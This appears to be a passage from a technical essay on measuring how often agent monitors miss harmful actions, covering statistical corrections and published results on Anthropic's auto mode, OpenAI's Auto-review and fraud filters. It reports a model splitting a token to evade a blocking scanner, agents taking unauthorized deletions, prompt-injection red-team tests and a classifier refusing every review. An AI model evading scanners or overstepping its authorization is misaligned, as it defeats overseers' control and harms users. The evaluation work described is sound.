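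Measuring specificity to a tenth of a percentage point takes a lot of checking. If a panel of experts confirms that 10,000 actions are harmless and reviewers mislabel 10 of them, estimated specificity is 99.9%. The uncertainty in that figure alone puts the corrected rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.18%. With only 1,000 such actions, the interval would include zero.

The million-action audit in the previous section is even more exposed to this problem. Reviewers found 2 harmful actions among 5,000 unflagged ones, and each counted as 199 in the estimate. Reviewers with a specificity of 99.96% would produce about two such finds even if none of the 5,000 actions were harmful. When harm is rare, there are few positive labels, so a second, more careful reviewer can check every one. That removes most of the false finds and leaves recall as the main source of error.

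Reviewers' recall is likely to be worse on a real log than in a test, because people miss more when there is less to find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, still a much higher rate than that of harmful agent actions, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse, because when most people miss a case, a majority usually misses it too.

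This effect can also distort the monitor's estimated recall. Suppose that reviewers recognize 90% of the harmful actions among the flagged ones, where harm is common, but only 50% among the unflagged ones. Correcting for these errors raises the audit's counts from 1,000 caught and 398 missed actions to 1,111 and 796, which lowers the monitor's estimated recall from 72% to 58%. The team should measure reviewers' error rates separately for flagged and unflagged actions. The team can also mix both kinds of action in one queue and hide the monitor's verdict, so that reviewers expect the same amount of harm in both.

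In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, annotators on a medical labelling platform got feedback on some images. They missed fewer cancers when half of the feedback images were cancerous, rather than 20% as in the real stream. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. An audit team could do much the same by adding known harmful actions to the queue, which would also provide a running estimate of reviewers' recall.

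### Letting a model do most of the reviewing

A model judge can label the whole log, but its raw count of harmful actions is biased in the same way as a person's. Agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how serious the bias is. Zhang and colleagues report that a person agreed with their model judge on 97 of 100 sampled authorization labels. This level of agreement is adequate when agents overstep in a fifth of runs. But if harm occurs in 0.1% of actions and the 3% disagreement is mostly false alarms, the judge would report about 30 false cases for each real one.

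In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges and tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six chatbots they studied. The corrected 95% intervals, which allow for uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and its error rates, contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

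People still have to label some cases to measure the judge's error rates, and the team could estimate the rate of misbehavior from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone. This is most likely when the outcome occurs about half the time and least likely when it is rare. In the example with a true rate of 0.11% and a recall of 90%, the judge's specificity must exceed about 99.92% to meet their condition. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would give a less precise estimate than having people label the same number of random actions.

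Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's rate over the whole log and use a random human-labelled sample to measure how far off it is:

**estimate = judge's rate in the log − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)**

Suppose a judge labels all 1,000,000 actions and marks 0.31% of them as harmful. People label a random sample of 10,000. In that sample, the judge marks 30 actions as harmful and people mark 14, and 12 actions are marked by both. The judge's rate is 0.30% and the human rate is 0.14%, so the judge overstates harm by 0.16 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 0.31% for all actions gives an estimate of 0.15%.

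The method makes no assumption about how the judge errs, but it does assume that the human labels are correct and that people label either a simple random sample or one drawn with known probabilities. In the second case, each correction gets the inverse-probability weight from the previous section.

Using the judge's labels as well as the human labels does not always improve precision, though. Human labels alone would give a rate of 0.14% with a standard error of 0.037 percentage points, while this estimate has a standard error of 0.045 points. The judge and the people disagreed on 20 actions, more than the 14 that were harmful, so the correction is noisier than the human rate.

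A later version fixes this by giving the judge less influence:

**estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the sample)**

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ also guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. When harm is rare, the best λ is close to the judge's precision, which in this example is 12 in 30, or 0.4. The estimate is then 0.144%, with a standard error of about 0.030 percentage points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take a sample of about 15,000.

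Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels no method can have a smaller variance than the version with the best λ without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if the human-labelled cases come from somewhere with a different rate of harm, such as last quarter's log. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still unbiased in that case, provided that the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both places. A team should therefore use prediction-powered inference if it has a fresh audit sample, and Rogan–Gladen if it has to rely on old labels.

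Borrowing a judge's error rates from one agent to correct estimates for another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined judges that graded two models' answers to the same exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A small denominator magnifies errors in the inputs. Applying the error rates measured on one model to both led to the confident but false conclusion that the worse model was better. A team that compares two versions of an agent should check the judge against human labels for each version.

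The correction also fails if the automated check never reports harm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set, the model judge had recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the judge's notes had no effect on it. With a recall of zero and no false alarms, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero divided by zero. A zero from an automated reviewer may therefore mean that its findings are not connected to the reported result. Sending a few known harmful actions through the whole system would reveal this fault.

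### When the judge and the monitor share blind spots

Many teams would use one model as the monitor and another as the judge to check it. This works if the judge is as likely to recognize harmful actions the monitor missed as those it caught. Suppose that 100 actions are harmful and the monitor flags 70. If the judge recognizes 80% of both groups, it finds 56 flagged and 24 unflagged actions, and the estimated recall is 70%, which is correct. If it recognizes 80% of the flagged actions but only 20% of the unflagged ones, it finds 56 flagged and 6 unflagged actions, and the estimated recall is about 90%.

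Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Using models from different vendors helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These studies didn't use logs of harmful agent actions, so the amount of overlap may differ for those logs.

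The usual corrections don't remove this problem. A Rogan–Gladen correction with a single recall for the judge would leave the monitor's apparent recall at 90%, because it would scale up the 56 and the 6 by the same factor. Sending people only the cases on which the judge and the monitor disagree also fails, because harm that both miss never reaches them. People need to label a random sample of the actions that both models classify as harmless. Prediction-powered inference then gives the right answer on average. But the judge adds no information about harm it can't detect, so the estimate for that kind of harm is only as precise as the human sample allows.

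### Estimating harm that two monitors both missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between what two imperfect searches find to estimate how much both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that two monitors read the same log and reviewers check their flags. Monitor A has 60 confirmed finds and monitor B has 50, of which 30 are the same actions. B found 30 of A's 60, so B's recall appears to be 50%. If B's 50 finds are half of all the harm, there are 100 harmful actions:

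**total = finds by A × finds by B / finds in common = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100**

The two monitors found 80 different actions between them. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 100, which leaves 20 that neither found. This method doesn't require reviewing unflagged actions, which makes it attractive when random sampling finds almost nothing.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to catch the harmful actions A found as the ones A missed, which is usually false for two monitors with similar training. Suppose there are 150 harmful actions, of which A finds 60 and B finds 50. If the monitors were independent, about 20 actions would appear in both sets, and the formula would correctly give 150. But if both are good at recognizing dangerous file deletions and poor at recognizing leaks by email, they might share 30, and the formula would give 100. B's recall looks higher than it is because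 both monitors tend to miss the same actions. A kind of harm that neither monitor can recognize adds nothing to the estimate.

A team can reduce the error by choosing monitors that work differently, such as a set of rules on commands and a model that reads the user's request, and by computing the estimate separately for each kind of action. It can also state how strong the dependence between monitors might be. The number of harmful actions that both monitors missed is 20 times an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent monitors and larger when they tend to find and miss the same actions. If the team believes the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, the total is between 100 and 140. In the example with 150 harmful actions, the odds ratio was 3.5, and the team could not have learned that from the three counts. When random human labels are available, they are a better basis for the estimate, and capture–recapture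 is mainly useful as a warning that some cases are still unknown.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

All of these methods start from logged actions, but telemetry can lose records when a component restarts, and an agent may have a route to a tool that bypasses the log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from every log, with several logs in place of the monitors.

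In the main experiment, two processes replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger kept the true count. Three other records each captured only some of the actions: the agent side's telemetry, the receiving server's access log, and the final state of the environment, including sent messages. Both telemetry streams passed through relays, which Theodoro shut down together in each run and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. Runs had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log.

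The estimate compared actions seen in either telemetry log with actions visible in the final state. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded the other 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical faults, many apparently caused by the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, too few to establish Theodoro's target success rate of 90%.

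With only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The relays had failed at the same time, so an action missing from one log was usually missing from the other. The remaining records overlapped heavily, which made both logs look nearly complete, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Two monitors that share a blind spot produce the same error. Here it came from shutting the relays down together, so logs that fail independently might not do as badly.

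The final state missed about 40% of actions because the agent had later overwritten or undone them. But it showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so its misses had little to do with the outage, which made it useful as a second list.

Theodoro derives six conditions from this experiment and four earlier studies, in which the logs were complete and a simulation removed records:

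| Condition | Result when it did not hold |
| --- | --- |
| No trusted counter numbers every action | The counter's last number gives the total, so there is nothing to estimate |
| Analysts can match records of the same action exactly | Matching by what the action did gave intervals that held the true count 89% of the time in one setting and 40% in another |
| At least two logs list every action on each route, and no log loses a batch of actions as a unit | 76% when the agent could run many actions in one script that no log broke down, and 47% when logs lost a script's lines together |
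| One record is of a different kind from the others | 10 of 277 runs |
| That record shows the actions lost by the other logs as often as it shows the rest | 19% when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that it couldn't show |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% when logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time |

The estimates did not reveal these failures. When the fifth condition failed at that level, for instance, the intervals barely widened, so a team has to check the conditions by examining how its logging works. The experiment tested only one setup, with replayed sessions, and no agent in it tried to hide anything. An agent that deletes its own records would probably violate the fifth condition, because it would choose which ones to delete.

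### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing labels

An analyst may know how many actions are missing from the log but not how many of them were harmful. A reviewer may also be unable to label a logged action, perhaps because the log cut off the command. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to bound a rate without assuming anything about such cases. The analyst computes the rate twice, first counting every missing or unlabelled action as harmless, then counting every one as harmful. The true rate must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error and wrong labels.

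These bounds are useless when applied to everything that reviewers didn't read. In the million-action audit, reviewers read 5,500 actions and found 102 harmful ones, so without the random sampling the base rate could be anything from 0.01% to 99.5%. The bounds become informative when few labels are missing, but if harm is rare, the missing share must be very small. If 0.14% of the logged actions are harmful and 1% of all actions are missing from the log, the base rate is between 0.14% and 1.14%, and the missing actions account for most of the upper limit.

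Undecided labels within the audit sample have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers can't decide on 10 of the 500 flagged actions they read and 10 of the 5,000 unflagged ones. Enforcement would wrongly block between 3,900 and 4,000 actions, so the estimate of false alarms barely changes. But each undecided unflagged action stands for 199 actions, so the number of missed harmful actions is between 398 and 2,388, and the monitor's recall is between 30% and 73%. If undecided cases were recorded as harmless, the estimated recall would be 72%, and readers wouldn't see the rest of the range.

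The analyst can usually make a reasonable assumption about the undecided cases and show how much the recall estimate depends on it. Recall is at least 68% if the undecided cases are at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as the actions that reviewers could decide on, but it could be as low as 46% if they are up to 1,000 times as likely. Resolving the undecided cases may be easier. Asking ten users what they had requested, or recovering ten truncated commands, would remove this part of the uncertainty, but another thousand random reviews would not.

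## What published figures on coding agents measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how well their monitors classify coding agents' actions. Neither company describes an audit in which reviewers label a random sample of flagged and unflagged actions. Most of the figures come from selected cases, and how those cases were selected determines which rate a figure can estimate.

### The three test sets behind auto mode

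When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it tested the classifier on three sets of actions. In the classifier's first stage, a fast filter checks each action and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions that the filter flags.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
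| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorized | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A rate of 0.4% is about 40 blocked calls in 10,000. Anthropic calls this a false positive rate but doesn't describe anyone labelling the calls. If it counted every block as a mistake, then 0.4% is the flag rate, and the false positive rate is lower if any of the 40 blocks were correct. A flag rate of 0.4% would also limit the share of calls that could be harmful. With recall of 83%, that share could be at most 0.4% / 0.83, or 0.48%, because otherwise the classifier would have flagged more calls. On either reading, 0.4% is a good guide to how often auto mode would interrupt Anthropic's employees.

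The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or a flag came later. The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 of the 52, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% that accounts only for chance. The set excludes any action that nobody noticed, which is the verification bias described earlier. Anthropic also used the set to tune the classifier's fast filter and to compare versions that read more or less of the session. A design chosen this way usually does somewhat better on its test set than on new cases. For both reasons, the true miss rate is probably above 17%, by an unknown amount.

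Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

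The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrow interval, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it covers only the kinds of leak that Anthropic thought to generate.

None of the three sets gives a rate of misbehavior. Anthropic gathered the 52 actions because they were harmful and generated the 1,000 leaks itself, so their numbers don't reflect how often agents do such things. The same error rates are compatible with very different base rates, as these counts per million actions show:

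| Base rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1% | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

At a base rate of 0.01%, about 49 in 50 denials would be mistakes. At 1%, about one in three would be, and the classifier would flag 1.2% of all actions. Anthropic's own traffic could therefore have a 1% base rate only if the company had removed harmful calls from the 10,000 before counting blocks.

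### What people catch and what the classifier catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approval. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through them. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

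Because the researchers planted the dangerous commands, they knew about every one, including those that both the tester and auto mode approved and that could otherwise have gone unnoticed. The study therefore measures recall directly, but only for clearly dangerous commands, and it doesn't measure how often agents propose them. Recall also doesn't account for safe commands that a monitor blocks, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work.

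Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This table gives some idea of how much a test set of noticed actions can understate the miss rate. Auto mode missed 11% of all the commands, but its miss rate would have appeared to be 4% if Anthropic had kept only the 143 commands that testers refused. The commands that people notice also seem to be easier for the classifier to catch.

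The same dependence would make a capture–recapture estimate too low. Treating the testers and auto mode as two independent searches gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. That total implies that both missed about 35 commands, but they actually both missed 110.

### Attacks and unclear permissions

Other tests of auto mode used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had worked to stop, and Anthropic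 warns against reading it as the miss rate on real traffic.

In another evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% for new scenarios, rather than the 0.4% it would give for 720 independent attempts.

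Results were much worse in tests where the user meant no harm but left the limits of the task unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each request had a clear goal but left the exact targets, the number of things affected or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

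The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check since users can review them through version control. The agent often edited the file that stored the system's state when the expected command-line tool wasn't available. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. The 70% is useful to a developer improving the classifier, but a user who wants to know how much harm gets past auto mode needs the 81%.

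The reported rates imply 142 unauthorized actions, more than half of the total and a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% and that readers shouldn't extrapolate it to production. They also had a person check 50 of their labels, which came from a model judge. The person disagreed with six, and reversing all six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

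The standard behind the labels matters more than the judge's mistakes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in newer versions of three products:

| Product | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
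| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates can't be used to rank the monitors, because each monitor judged only its own agent's actions. They are also noisy. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions to the same classifier, it missed 10 of them one time and 16 another.

Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke only rules that did not appear in the user's request or in any tool's output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, which the monitor had no way of knowing. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change. On the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and each monitor blocked 3% or less of the authorized actions.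 When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorized action.

The high miss rates therefore mostly measure how often a monitor fails to infer an unstated rule. This risk is real because users do leave rules unstated, but the benchmark can't show how often such failures happen in practice. The improvement is also probably larger than users would get, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key.

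They also found a case in which a lower miss rate was misleading. Replacing Claude Code's classifier model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer each of the 197 times an action reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorized actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Harm in flagged sessions

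Anthropic's August 2026 article also compares real sessions from May and June that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

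Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, 63 of which contained serious harm. If it also flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of them would contain serious harm. If it flagged 3,000, 72 would. Auto mode would have the worse record if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

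Flagging could differ because auto mode lets sessions run longer, which gives the pipeline more chances to find something suspicious. It could also differ if the pipeline flags sessions for attempts that the classifier then blocks. The flagged auto mode sessions would then include many in which no harm occurred, which alone would lower their share with serious harm. Both figures omit harm in sessions that the pipeline didn't flag.

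Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may have had different projects or habits from those who kept manual approval. It's hard to say which group would have had more harm under the same rules. Repeating the comparison today would involve different groups, because recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Most people in manual mode would be there because they or their company had chosen it.

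Grading errors, on the other hand, could make auto mode look worse than it is. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both groups, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a much larger ratio than the measured one. The comparison is still weaker evidence for auto mode than the tester study, in which a person and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Denials per action, per review and per session

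As shown earlier, false alarms alone could explain why about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial. OpenAI's figures for Codex show how much a denial rate depends on the denominator. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review denied 7 of the other 720. That is 0.07% of all actions but 1% of the actions that Auto-review checked. At that rate, if denials were independent, 10% of sessions would contain a denial if each session had about 150 actions, about 11 of them reviewed. Gusto's 10% therefore can't be compared with another team's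 figure without knowing how long the sessions were.

OpenAI measured Auto-review's usability on requests that OpenAI employees had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a false positive rate only if the employees were right to approve every request. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a person's approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless.

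Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions that resulted from planted instructions. The 99.3% covers running remote code, leaking secrets and uploading data. Recall fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the additional cases because it classified them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions. If so, the lower figure partly reflects a disagreement about what should count as harmful.

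They also report 96.1% recall on a harder benchmark, where a session counted as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it. This is a generous test, because the rejected action doesn't have to be the harmful one. A monitor that rejected 0.9% of harmless actions at random would "catch" about 24% of sessions with 30 reviewed actions.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that red-teamers, who deliberately try to defeat a system, misled Auto-review into approving commands it shouldn't have. They also don't expect it to stop an agent that hides its intentions, since the agent could make a request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

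### OpenAI's alerts and employee reports

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end, so it comes closer to a log-only record than auto mode or Auto-review does. In March 2026 the company reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming. With 20 million sessions, for example, that would be one alert per 20,000 sessions. This rate measures how often the monitor raises alerts rather than how often agents misbehave, and red-teaming inflates it.

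Gaps in coverage also matter at this scale. Less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, ran outside the monitor, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000, which is 20 times the number of alerts.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had caught everything that employees reported on their own. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If a monitor catches all of 10 independent cases, its recall could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 cases, that lower limit rises to 97%. But these limits apply only to the kind of misbehavior that employees notice and report, and a monitor that catches all of it could still miss a good deal of the rest. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode caught 96% of the commands that people refused and 88% of those they approved.

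Some harm is also hard to detect from single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one session, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so reviewers who label actions one at a time could label them all harmless, and the estimated base rate would then omit the harm.

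OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. It tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI already knew about all of these incidents, so the test has the same limitation as Anthropic's 52 overeager actions.

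## How fraud teams measure what they block

Payment companies have long had trouble telling whether the payments they block were fraudulent, and teams with agent monitors will have the same problem once they start blocking. When a fraudulent card payment goes through, the cardholder usually disputes it and the bank takes the money back from the seller. This reversal, called a chargeback, shows the fraud team that the payment was fraudulent. A blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the team never finds out whether the block was right.

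### What a live filter hides

A team with a live filter can count its blocks but can't see how many of them stopped fraud, so it doesn't know the filter's precision. It doesn't know the recall either, because it sees only the fraud that got through. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a judge has to release a defendant to learn whether they would fail to return to court. A live fraud filter removes the labels for the cases it flagged, whereas with verification bias, described earlier, the missing labels are usually for the cases a test did not flag.

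The missing outcomes also damage later models. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, describes a model that blocked payments with a risk score above 50. A year later, the team trained a new model with the same features and algorithm, and it performed much worse. Manapat blamed the first model's blocking more than any change in fraudsters' behavior. The clearest frauds had been blocked, so they had no outcomes for the new model to learn from. *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan's talk about Stripe, warns that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect that fraud.

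Companies that publish error rates for live filters need to explain how they measured them. Stripe's *How we built it* says that its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but doesn't explain how Stripe measured this. The same article puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. If both figures are right, then out of a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent and the filter wrongly blocks about 999 others. Even if the filter catches every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocks are fraudulent.

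### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have the same gap, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They call methods for guessing these missing outcomes "reject inference". In a simple version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones and then trains a new model on both groups.

The guesses are reasonable if the accept-or-reject decision depended only on information the model also has, because accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details are then equally likely to default. But a loan officer may have rejected people because of court judgments that aren't in the data, and the model would then underestimate their risk. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading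 evaluations.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check these guesses because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation for the missing outcomes was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. They also found that tests on previously accepted applicants were misleading about which methods worked.

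Payment companies still use this approach. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud model at eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. For the blocked payments, they used a newer model's risk score in place of the missing outcome. This raised precision weighted by payment value by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with training on approved payments alone, across three recall levels from 80% to 90%.

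Qu and colleagues warn against treating these scores as true labels. If the older system blocked payments because of information the newer model lacks, training can carry over the older system's bias. The test labels came from chargebacks, so the gain was presumably measured on payments the older system had approved. *SR-Fraud* (2026) has a similar limit, because it tests a fraud-detecting agent on 16,140 payments that had already passed an earlier filter. It treats its results as conditional on that group.

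### Shadow tests behind a live filter

In a shadow test, a new fraud model scores live payments while the existing model still makes the decisions. This is log-only mode with another filter already in place, and the existing filter removes outcomes that the test needs. Suppose that the two models score a million payments, with these invented results:

| Which model flags the payment | Payments | Frauds | Does the team see the outcome? |
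| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 8,000 | 6,400 | No |
| Only the new one | 4,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Only the old one | 2,000 | 600 | No |
| Neither | 986,000 | 2,000 | Yes |

The new model flags 12,000 payments, of which 7,400 are fraudulent, so its precision is 62%. It catches 74% of the 10,000 frauds, compared with 70% for the old model. But the team sees outcomes for only 4,000 of the payments the new model flags, and 1,000 of those are fraudulent, so its precision appears to be 25%. Its recall appears to be 33%, because it catches 1,000 of the 3,000 frauds whose outcomes the team sees. The new model looks bad because the old one has already blocked the frauds that both flag.

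The test does show that running the new model alongside the old one would catch 1,000 more frauds and wrongly block 3,000 more payments. Replacing the old model with the new one would also release the 2,000 payments that only the old model flags, and the test can't show how many of those are fraudulent.

Tests on historical data have the same gap. Stripe lets sellers try a proposed rule on past payments and sorts the matches by what happened to them, but matches that an earlier rule blocked have no fraud outcome. In *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, Zamir recommends waiting at least 30 days, and preferably 90, before relying on a payment's outcome, because chargebacks take time to arrive.

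A live filter's log is therefore better for evaluating a stricter rule than a looser one. If the filter blocks transactions scoring above 50, the log can show the outcomes of the additional transactions that a threshold of 40 would block, but not of those that a threshold of 62 would release. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this asymmetry in a method they call contraction. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would hold, so outcomes from their cases can help evaluate a stricter rule.

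### Stripe lets some suspected fraud through

To solve this, Stripe let through a random share of the payments it would normally block. In Manapat's first example, the system scores a million payments. It allows the 900,000 with low scores, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. It would normally block the other 100,000, but it lets each one through with 5% probability. About 5,000 go through, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent.

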